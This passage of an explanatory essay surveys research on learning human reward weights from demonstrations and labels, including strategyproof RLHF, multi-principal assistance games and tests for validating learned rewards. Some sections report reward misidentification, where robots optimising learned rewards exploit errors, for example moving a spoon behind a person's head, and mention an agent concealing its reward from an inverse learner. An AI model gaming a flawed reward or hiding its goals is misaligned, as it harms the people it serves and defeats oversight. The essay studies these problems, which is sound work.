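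The difference matters on the trip where she could save three minutes by making five extra turns. The faster route would gain her 0.5 units of reward if she mildly dislikes turns, but lose her 0.33 if she strongly dislikes them. At even odds, the learner slightly favours the faster route. Unlike a learner with a single teacher model, it also accounts for the chance that this route is wrong for her, so it would give up to 0.17 units of reward to ask her first.

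A different kind of trip might reveal which strategy she uses. Suppose she also drives to the market and can choose between two routes, both without turns, one of which takes two minutes longer. The learner already knows how much she values a minute, so only her strategy is uncertain. A literal driver would take the faster route 88% of the time, and a careful one would take it 98% of the time.

This works only if she teaches the same way on both trips. If she only wants to teach the system about turns, she may exaggerate on the way to the station and drive normally to the market. The learner would then infer that she is literal and assign high probability to the wrong penalty.

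Losey and O'Malley also assume that a person's strategy stays constant and that the robot's actions don't affect it. They suggest a robot could allow for change by gradually discounting old evidence. That would help with a driver who stops exaggerating once the system responds, but it would also discard good evidence from drivers who never change.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

The station example has a tie even though the learner considers only two strategies. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens if the learner rules out no strategies.

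They describe a person as a pair, a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all her skill and biases, and would also contain any teaching strategy. To make the learner's job as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what she would do in every situation. The learner then only has to split her policy π into a planner and a reward such that *p*(*R*) = π.

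Every reward passes this test, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. The learner therefore can't exclude any reward, and whatever policy it follows, some reward that fits her behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Watching the driver on more roads would have helped with the toll weight, but it doesn't help here, because for any reward there is also a planner that produces whatever the driver does on those roads.

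A planner that ignores the reward seems contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd explanations of a driver who always takes the main road turn out to be very simple:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
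- She is rewarded for doing exactly what she does, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She is penalized for doing exactly what she does, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these pairs can be written as a description of the teacher's behaviour plus a few lines of code. No valid pair can be much shorter than that description, because it has to reproduce the behaviour.

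A fourth rival pair reverses the sign of her true reward and changes her true planner so that it reverses the sign back. Under this pair, the driver loves turns but systematically fails to get them. Its description is barely longer than the true pair's, so a learner that prefers simpler explanations would give the two similar odds. If the learner gave them equal odds and ruled out everything else, the average reward for every action would be zero, and it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

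These results hold for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible account of a person is also much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account would have to include the size of every bias, and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person can change her mind. The reversed reward is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

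People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and how sensibly they pursue it. These beliefs can't come from observing behaviour alone. Losey and O'Malley's learner also relies on such an assumption, because none of the strategies it considers involves a person trying to minimise her reward. Joint inference may therefore still work despite the theorem, but the result depends on which strategies the designer leaves out.

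### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a learner could infer people's biases with only a few weak assumptions. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumed only that people make random mistakes couldn't infer whether she had wanted to finish earlier or later.

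Their learner represents the planner as a neural network and fits it to behaviour. It assumes that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. It must also assume either that it knows the person's reward on some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. If it knows some rewards, as with the driver's market trip, it can learn the planner on those tasks and use it on the rest. If the person is close to optimal, the network starts as a copy of an optimal planner, and the learner then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

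Shah and colleagues simulated 12 teachers on 14-by-14 grids. Six chose without noise. One of these was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation (in two versions, one of which foresaw the temptation). The other six were noisy versions of the same teachers. The table averages the reward that a machine would earn by acting on the inferred weights, as a share of the maximum:

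| Learner | Noise-free teachers | Noisy teachers | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal teacher | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann teacher | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, starts near optimal and then adjusts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learns everything with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
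| Exact planner, assumes a near-optimal teacher | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions on average. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because they concluded that the network lost far more by planning only approximately than it gained by learning the planner. With an optimal teacher, for whom its assumption was true, the exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with about 87% for a learned one. But over all 12 teachers, the exact planner did worse than either of the main learned versions, so the approximation seems worth accepting when a designer doesn't know how noisy people are.

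The learner with no starting point is an extreme case that shows the theorem matters in practice. It predicted the optimal teacher's moves on new grids better than any other version, with 72% correct, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

The demonstrators were all simulated, and none was trying to teach. A real teacher would plan partly around her idea of the learner, so her planning could change from one week to the next, even on the same task. Both of the successful methods assume that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks, and that assumption would then fail.

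A bias can also help a learner that knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever her reward weights are, so her behaviour reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for whichever prize she values more. Similarly, a careful driver's choices carry more information than a literal driver's, provided the learner knows she is being careful.

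### An assistant trained on a model of people

*AssistanceZero*, the largest system of this kind so far, forms its assumptions about people by imitating them. It trains an assistant for a building game based on Minecraft, in which players place and break blocks. The person can see a plan of the house she has to build, but the assistant can't. Each correct block earns them both 1 point, and each incorrect block loses them both 1. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many to list, so the assistant's neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position. The network also predicts the person's next action, and the assistant uses both predictions to plan ahead.

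The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant, and they built eight models of one. Two chose actions to maximise reward, and one of those approximated the Boltzmann model. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half the sessions alone and half with a human helper. The last three combined imitation with planning. The table compares four of the models with people who built alone. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicted people's actions, so lower is better.

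| Model of the person | Cross-entropy | Share of house built after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, roughly Boltzmann | 12.23 | 96% |
| Reward-maximising, with planning | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The roughly Boltzmann builder built much too fast and predicted people worst. Pure imitation predicted them best but built too slowly, perhaps because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose the model that combined imitation with planning. Working with that simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179.

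Sixteen real people then built the same house several times: alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone broke one or two wrong ones.

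The models account for adaptation only partly. Half of the recordings include a human helper, so they capture whatever people did to make themselves understood to that helper. The chosen model also uses earlier moves, so it can represent people with different levels of skill. But it stayed fixed while the assistant trained, and its data came from people who had never used the finished assistant. If a player discovered that breaking one block makes the assistant break several, she might start breaking blocks as a signal, and the assistant would interpret this using a model of people who had never used it. Each participant built only one complete house with the assistant, so they had little time to develop such habits.

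The study also measured helpfulness rather than accuracy. An assistant can help build a house by digging the foundations, even with little idea of what the house will look like.

### When both sides keep learning

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the fixed model of the person altogether. In their repeated games, the person and the assistant both go on learning, and the guarantee of 63% compares them with the best fixed pair of strategies. If *r*ₜ is the reward in round *t* of *T*, the quantity that has to stay small is

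$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\,\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H,\pi_A)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where π_H is a rule from the person's wishes to her actions, and π_A is a rule from her actions to the assistant's. The total shortfall grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks, but slowly. Halving that limit takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree in advance on a code for announcing changes of plan, it takes only about four times as many.

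In every round, the person has to run an algorithm on all her past wishes to work out a good plan for both players, then carry out her half. The assistant's part is much simpler. For each action she might take, it keeps a separate record of which responses have worked well, giving more weight to recent rounds in case she changes what her actions mean.

The assistant can therefore play well with her without recovering her reward. Suppose she presses a blue button when she wants coffee and a red one when she wants tea. After enough rounds, the assistant brings coffee when she presses blue because that has worked before. It may know how much reward coffee brings when she presses blue, but it has no estimate of θ. If someone adds hot chocolate to the menu, the assistant can't predict from its records when she would prefer it.

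The guarantee also requires that her sequence of wishes be fixed before play begins, so her wishes may change, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this condition necessary with a game in which the assistant guesses her wish from a signal. With 100 possible wishes and 99 signals, some fixed code would be right in at least 99% of rounds. But an opponent who picks each wish after studying the previous rounds can keep the pair's expected success at 50% or less.

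The assistant avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it sees the reward after every round as well as the teacher's behaviour. Outside a game, the reward might come from the teacher's own ratings. But ratings are also behaviour, so the learner would again need to know whether she gives five stars because she is pleased or because she wants to encourage the learner.

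## What if the teacher wants the learner to infer something false?

In a CIRL game, the teacher never gains by misleading the learner, because the two share one reward. But many machines serve several people with different wishes, and some teachers are paid for something other than the learner's success.

Pay can lead a teacher to mislead the learner without intending to. Suppose a company pays the driver a fixed sum for each recorded trip to the station. She values the main road 1 unit more than the back streets, but the back streets save two minutes, which she could put toward another paid trip. If each saved minute earns her more than half a unit, she takes the back streets, and the learner concludes that she doesn't mind turns. People who share a machine have a more direct motive to mislead it, because they can benefit from the false inference itself.

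### Two commuters and one car

Suppose the driver and a neighbour share a self-driving car that takes them both to the station. Each of them loses 1 unit per minute. A turn costs her 0.5 and him 0.1. The car asks both for their penalty per turn and plans with the average, which maximises their combined reward if they are honest. She can do better by claiming that a turn costs her 0.7:

| | She claims 0.5 (the truth) | She claims 0.7 |
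|---|---|---|
| Average penalty per turn | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Route the car takes | Back streets | Main road |
| Her true reward | −13 | −12 |
| His true reward | −10.6 | −12 |
| Total | −23.6 | −24 |

She gains 1 and he loses 1.4. He can get the back streets again by claiming to enjoy turns, and she can respond by exaggerating more. If the car accepts only penalties between 0 and 1, she wins by claiming 1, because the average is then at least 0.5. If the upper limit is 0.6 instead, he wins by claiming 0. Once both exaggerate, the route depends on the range the designer happened to allow.

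### What it takes to remove the incentive

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for preference labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label which of two outputs they prefer, and a system learns a reward from the labels. In the paper, each of *k* people has her own reward weights, and the system tries to maximise their average reward. A dishonest person picks false weights and labels every pair as someone with those weights would.

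An algorithm is strategyproof if nobody can gain by doing this, whatever labels the others give:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

Here J_i is person *i*'s true expected reward and π̂ is the policy that the algorithm learns. D_i\* is her honest data, D̃_i is data from any false weights, and D₋ᵢ is everyone else's data. An algorithm is ε-strategyproof if she can never gain more than ε by lying.

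Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods fail this test, one that maximises average reward and one that maximises the reward of whoever does worst. In their example for the first method, one person cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2. Output A has half a unit of each feature, while output B has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both people are honest, the system picks A, because A's total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75. But if the first person pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as he likes feature 1, the system picks B, and his reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

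A single liar can do much more damage than this by claiming to love a feature that nobody values, including him, but that is plentiful in the output he slightly prefers. If the system lets one person claim a weight as large as everyone else's combined, it may choose an output that is almost worthless to everyone.

Ordinary RLHF has a related weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when people differ in ways the system can't detect, RLHF in effect combines their labels using the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. A labeller can help her favourite under this rule by marking its closest rival as worse in every comparison.

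### The price of honesty

Removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof algorithm achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, however many labels it has. The proof treats the algorithm as a voting rule and applies a theorem from the 1970s by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Under that theorem, if a rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can ever gain by lying, it must always follow one particular person. Rules that use chance can also pick that person at random, or choose between two fixed outcomes.

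This can greatly reduce the total value to the group. Suppose ten people are choosing a restaurant. Each has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the rest. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total of 9.9, but a rule that follows one person's first choice gives a total of about 1, even if it picks that person at random.

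Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding an assumption and settling for approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Find the weights that best explain each person's labels (the maximum-likelihood estimates, or MLEs).
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights behind the labels.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across people instead of the average, using every combination of weights in the regions.
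4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over the resulting medians.

The median makes exaggeration less useful. If three people have penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 per turn, and the last one claims 5, the average rises from 0.3 to 1.8 but the median stays at 0.3.

People can still manipulate a median when features come in bundles. Suppose a detour adds one unit of scenery and one toll, and three people have scenery and toll weights of 3 and −2, 1 and −4, and 0 and 0. The median weights are 1 for scenery and −2 for tolls, so the car does not take the detour. The first person values the detour at +1. If he claims not to mind tolls, the median toll weight becomes 0 and the car takes the detour.

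The algorithm rules out such bundles with the extra assumption that the system can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. Then only the sign of each median weight matters, and a person can't push the sign in the direction she wants by lying. Road networks rarely satisfy this assumption, because routes with fewer turns usually take longer.

Under this assumption, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof if it knew the weights each person had chosen to report. Because it has to estimate them, lying can still gain a person something, but with high probability no more than about

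$$\kappa_i \sqrt{d/n}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of labels per person, and κ_i is large if the pairs she labels say little about some of the policies the system might choose. To halve the limit, the designer needs four times as many labels.

If k people each give n labels and all are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about √(d/k) plus a term proportional to k√(d/n). Adding people shrinks the first term but increases the second, so doubling the number of people requires four times as many labels from each to keep the second term constant.

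The first part also depends on the median being close to the average, which is true when people's weights are spread symmetrically but not when they are skewed. Suppose 60 out of 100 people slightly dislike a feature (−0.1) and 40 love it (+1). The average weight is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the algorithm avoids the feature, and asking more people like these wouldn't help.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave out the estimation problem and ask which rules for combining reported weights are strategyproof. They adapt a test from economics. A rule is strategyproof exactly when, whatever everyone else reports, a person's honest report gets her the best outcome that any report of hers could get. The averaging car fails this test because the driver can get either road by changing her report, and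 her honest report gets her the worse one.

One strategyproof rule holds a separate vote on each pair of options and ignores how strongly people feel. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, but the 60 people with a mild dislike would again outvote the 40 who love the feature. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls full strategyproofness too restrictive. Its method instead limits how much a group can gain by lying and makes it best for each group to be honest about its first choice.

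### From labels to demonstrations

The definition of strategyproofness carries over to demonstrations if we replace labels with recorded behaviour. The impossibility result also carries over, as long as people care only about what the machine does afterwards. The median could too, if the learner can estimate each person's weights separately and the features don't come in bundles.

The limit on the gain from lying doesn't carry over as easily to demonstrations. A labeler can't change κ_i because someone else chooses the pairs, but a demonstrator chooses what to show, so she can avoid situations that would reveal a preference she wants to hide. She also doesn't have to behave like someone with any particular set of weights.

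On the other hand, a false demonstration may leave the teacher worse off in a way that a false label does not, since someone who pretends to like a slow road, for example, has to drive down it.

### Voting by demonstration

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends CIRL to a robot that serves several people with different rewards. The people demonstrate first, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each demonstration works like a vote on what the robot should do, and people can use it to misrepresent their rewards.

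A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, shows how to work out a dishonest demonstration for a maximum-entropy learner that pools everyone's paths. Since this learner matches the average feature totals, person *i* can look for a path that cancels out the others' influence:

$$\tau_i = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \Big\lVert\, \phi(\tau) - \Big(N\phi_{\theta_i} - \sum_{j\ne i}\phi(\tau_j)\Big) \Big\rVert^2$$

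As before, φ(τ) lists the feature totals of a path, and φ_θᵢ lists the totals the learner would expect from someone with her true weights. *N* is the number of people. A computer can solve this quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the learner.

Suppose the shared car learns from recordings of both commuters' own drives, with β = 1. The model predicts that she will average 1.6 turns per morning and he will average 4.8. If both drive as predicted, the car infers a penalty of 0.31 per turn and takes the back streets. To cancel his influence, she would have to make 2 × 1.6 − 4.8 = −1.6 turns. The closest she can get is zero, by taking the main road every morning. The inferred penalty then rises to 0.40, and the car takes the main road.

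Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to make demonstrations matter to the people who give them. Person *i* then maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i(\tau_{\text{robot}})$$

Here β is how much the teacher cares about the reward from her own demonstration relative to the reward from the robot's later actions, not the rationality coefficient it was earlier. If every path is worth a whole number of points between 0 and M, a worse demonstration loses her at least β points, and she can gain at most M from the robot. When β is greater than M, she never gains overall by lying, whatever rule the robot uses. The paper calls such an arrangement collegial.

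A smaller β can also help. Suppose three people share a car that will take the route most of them demonstrate, or a random one if there is a tie. One of them values the coast road at 0.5, the forest road at 0.4 and the motorway at 0.1. She expects one of the others to choose the forest road and the other to choose the motorway. If she only has to name a route, honesty produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average, while naming the forest road gives it a majority and earns her 0.4. If she has to drive the route once herself, honesty earns her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, which is more than the 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 she would get by lying.

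Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, with three voters and three options, someone could gain by lying for a third of all possible preferences when people announce their choices, but only for a ninth when they demonstrate them. People who are nearly indifferent between their two favourites still have a reason to lie. Longer demonstrations reduce the incentive further, because each dishonest choice loses more reward.

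But demonstrations are useful partly because a few can guide a machine for years. If the car drives the chosen route 250 times after one demonstration, β is only 1/250. In a simulated grid, the dishonest person became honest only when β was above 100. That number doesn't translate directly into rewards, because the simulation used the mismatch in feature totals to represent the robot's later behaviour. Still, the approach seems best suited to demonstrations from ordinary work, where the results affect the people doing it.

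A penalty for bad choices also doesn't stop a teacher from being more consistent than the learner's model predicts, though it can stop her from faking a favourite. The driver of the shared car gives up nothing by taking the main road every morning, because it really is her favourite. Fickinger and colleagues would count her as truthful, since they define truthfulness as choosing one of one's best options. The car still overestimates her dislike of turns because its model assumes that she makes mistakes.

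Even honest first choices don't tell the robot enough. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot reward each person only for choices she hasn't made before. An impatient person will then choose her options in order of preference, which reveals her ranking but not her weights.

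### Changing what people gain

A designer can also use payments to deter lying. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from economics charges each person for the loss her report causes others. In the shared car, the driver would gain 1 unit from her false claim, but her neighbour would lose 1.4. She would have to pay that 1.4, so she would be better off telling the truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical.

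When the teachers are paid workers, the designer can use pay as an incentive. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model people who decide both how much effort to make and whether to be honest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight of each worker's feedback so that honest workers gain more influence or pay over time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) combines bonuses with audits for workers who check an AI's output. Workers still made some effort when the designer had the wrong model of their costs, so imperfectly tuned incentives could still be useful.

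Some people also dislike lying, and *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a designer can use this by asking them directly for the truth. This might work better for labels than for demonstrations. A driver who always takes her favourite road has made no false statement, so she may not feel that she is lying.

### When a better model isn't enough

When a helpful teacher doesn't behave as the learner's model of her predicts, improving the model usually lets the learner recover more of what she meant. But if she wants to mislead the learner, it may learn from a better model only that it should ignore her.

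*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer who chooses between an apple and an orange while a seller watches. The seller uses Bayesian IRL to infer the buyer's preferences, then sets prices for a second sale based on them. Buyers who anticipate this choose in ways that reveal less about their preferences, and more sophisticated sellers reinterpret or disregard those choices.

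Suppose half of all buyers prefer apples, and the seller believes that buyers pick their favourite 90% of the time. When a buyer picks an apple, the seller is 90% sure that the buyer prefers apples. If buyers actually pick the nearer fruit whatever they prefer, the correct probability is 50%. A seller with the right model avoids a costly mistake but learns nothing about the buyer's preference from the choice. To learn more, the seller would have to change the buyer's incentives, for example by promising not to use the choice to set the price.

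*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) and *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) also cover cases of outright conflict. The second paper shows that an agent can conceal its reward from an inverse learner.

### Can the learner tell which kind of teacher it has?

A driver who takes the main road every morning may simply never make mistakes. She may instead be making her dislike of turns especially clear to help the learner, or trying to outweigh her neighbour. If all three explanations predict the same trips, even a learner that infers the teaching strategy along with the reward can't tell them apart.

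A designer might learn more by changing the situation. In Fickinger and colleagues' grid simulation, the same person did best by demonstrating honestly when her partner had similar tastes, but not when his were very different. The designer could therefore record the driver twice, first for a car that only she will use and then for the shared car. If she takes the main road on 73% of mornings in the first recording and on every morning in the second, she may well be trying to influence the average.

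This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a helpful teacher might also take more care when other people depend on the car, and a driver who expected the comparison could behave the same way both times.

Distrusting everyone would also be a mistake. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulations in which overly cautious agents wrongly concluded that a sincere partner was trying to trick them, and did worse as a result. A learner that dismissed a helpful driver's clear signals as manipulation would discard evidence she had made an effort to provide.

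The designer can often learn more about a teacher's motives from who uses the car and whether she is paid for the recordings than from how she drives. A teacher who is the car's only user and isn't paid has little to gain from making it learn a false penalty on turns. But if she shares the car with a neighbour who likes the back streets, she has an obvious reason to exaggerate her dislike of turns, even if her driving looks honest on every trip.

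## What evidence would show that the weights can be relied on?

A designer usually has to check inferred weights against something else the teacher has done, such as another demonstration, a correction or an answer to a question. A strategic teacher can shape that evidence too, so a good test score is weak evidence until we know which wrong weights would also score well.

### When someone knows the true reward

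Calculating regret requires knowing the true reward. In a simulation the programmer chooses that reward, so the regret is exact. Simulations are good at exposing faults in an algorithm and at measuring the harm when a teacher departs from the teacher model in a known way. But a simulated teacher can use only the strategies it was programmed with. For example, Milli and Dragan's pragmatic learner beat the literal one with simulated teachers but not with real people.

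Experimenters can instead recruit a real teacher and pay her by a known formula, as the coloured-tile experiments did. This fixes her true reward only if she cares about nothing except the payment. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found that people sometimes care about what a machine will learn from them. Their participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. People who believed that their choices would train an AI changed those choices to give it habits they wanted it to have, and were more likely to seek a fair share even if it cost them a few dollars. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the payouts were between $1 and $6.

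Suppose someone who would normally accept an offer of $2 rejects it to teach an AI that the offer is unfair. Under the payment formula, this is a $2 mistake. A literal learner that didn't know the formula would infer that she dislikes unfair offers more than she values $2. That would be wrong about her everyday choices, though it may describe how she wants the AI to behave. Payment is a safer guide to the true reward in a task that people have no moral views about, such as walking over coloured tiles.

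### With and without a learner watching

Researchers can also test for strategic teaching without knowing the reward, by recording the same person before and after telling her about the learner. If the driver takes the main road on 73% of ordinary mornings and 88% of mornings when she knows the car is learning, the learner's presence has probably changed her behaviour. Researchers would need about 110 mornings of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

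A difference would not show whether the driver was trying to inform the learner or mislead it, and if she guessed from the start that the car was recording her, there might be no difference. Her ordinary mornings should be recorded first, because WashU reports that people's changed behaviour persisted even after the researchers told them that their decisions were no longer training the AI.

### Accurate predictions, poor choices

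Another common test is to hold back some of the teacher's behaviour and see whether the inferred weights predict it. This can reveal that a learner has fitted noise in the data, but not that the teacher is consistently exaggerating. A learner that infers a penalty of 0.67 per turn from the exaggerating driver, instead of the true 0.5, will predict her future drives perfectly if she keeps exaggerating. Milli and Dragan's example of two kinds of driver also showed that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference of the weights.

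Good predictions can also hide errors when nobody is being strategic. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot movements. The comparisons came from a known reward, and the models had all the information they needed to recover it. The researchers then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one:

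| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the badly behaved robots higher scores than the successful ones, so the poor results were not a failure of training. In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements approached the person's mouth from the front. The distance between spoon and mouth therefore rose and fell with the signed difference in their positions, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The model learned to reward a low signed difference. That works well in front of the face, but it also scores moving the spoon behind the person's head higher than feeding them.

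The new comparisons couldn't reveal this error because they came from the same kinds of movements as the training data. The error showed up during optimisation, when the search for the highest score led the robot into situations that the data hardly covered. Tien and colleagues found that validation accuracy was not strongly correlated with performance, and some models with more than 99% test accuracy still produced bad behaviour.

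We can calculate how strongly optimisation magnifies a rare error when a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best policy then multiplies the old probability of each outcome *x* by an exponential factor:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x)/\lambda\big)$$

Suppose a learned reward is correct for 99% of outcomes, all of which are equally good, but overrates a harmful 1% by 5 units. If the penalty for changing the policy has strength λ = 1, the harmful outcomes make up 60% of what the new policy produces. If the penalty is halved to λ = 0.5, they make up 99.6%. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that ordinary prediction error is the wrong measure for a reward that a machine will optimise, because an outcome's weight grows exponentially with its learned reward. *CriticHack* (2026) found this problem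 in a model that judges robots from images, whose good average scores hid failures on the cases that optimisation made more common.

A teacher's choice of demonstrations can create a misleading correlation. Suppose a driver takes the main road because it has few turns, but she only teaches on dark mornings, and the main road is the only one with street lights. A learner might attribute her choice partly to the lights. Every trip she recorded has the same ambiguity, including those the designer held back for testing. A car using these weights might later send her along a well-lit road with a dozen turns.

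### The fewest demonstrations that pin down behaviour

A new task can show that a learner made the right choice for the wrong reason, as happened when the learner in the paperclip game moved to another workshop. But a new task helps only if it involves a trade-off that the old ones didn't settle. Research on machine teaching offers a way to identify such tasks. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows the right answer looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a particular algorithm to it.

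Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to a teacher who never makes mistakes. Suppose the driver makes four trips:

- To the station, she takes the main road, which is two minutes longer and has six fewer turns. A turn must therefore be at least as bad as a third of a minute.
- To the hospital, she accepts two turns to save four minutes, so a turn can't be worse than two minutes.
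- To the market, she takes the faster of two roads with no turns, so she doesn't enjoy spending time in the car.
- On a fourth trip, she accepts five extra turns to save three minutes, so a turn can't be worse than 0.6 minutes.

Each choice rules out half of all possible weights. The first and fourth trips together rule out every weight that the other two do, so a good teacher needs to demonstrate only the first and fourth. The remaining weights, under which a turn counts for between 0.33 and 0.6 minutes, form what Brown and Niekum call the behavioural equivalence class. Any of them would lead the machine to drive all four trips as she would, except weights that leave it indifferent between routes.

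Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does the same in larger problems:

1. Find the teacher's best policy and the feature totals that follow from each possible action.
2. List the limits that this policy places on the weights, and remove any that the others imply.
3. Generate possible demonstrations and work out which limits each one establishes.
4. Keep choosing the demonstration that establishes the most new limits until none remain.

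Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible teaching when demonstrations contain no errors. For greedy methods like SCOT, that figure normally describes how much a fixed number of demonstrations covers. SCOT's complete set of demonstrations can still be well above the smallest possible size, because the excess can grow with the logarithm of the number of constraints on the weights.

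On 20 random grids with eight features, SCOT chose an average of 17.2 single-step demonstrations, and a learner that used them took the wrong action in 0.7% of places. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes chose demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of the weights still consistent with them. Even its most careful version stopped after an average of 8.5 demonstrations, and the learner took the wrong action in 18.6% of places. That version also took almost three hours per grid, while SCOT took about a second.

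SCOT needs the true reward, so it serves mainly as a benchmark for how much a learner could have learned from a given number of demonstrations. But a designer could also run it on the inferred weights to find which demonstrations would be needed to establish them if they were right. If the driver has never faced a choice like the fourth trip, her data can't establish that a turn is worth less than 0.6 minutes, however well the weights fit.

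Brown and Niekum use a similar comparison to build a learner that assumes its demonstrations were chosen to teach. It favours rewards under which the demonstrations would be both good behaviour and about as informative as the best set of the same size. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But SCOT chose those demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how well the learner would learn from a person.

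### More kinds of feedback, more environments

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. If the teacher makes no mistakes, each kind of feedback shows that one path is at least as good as another, which again limits the possible weights.

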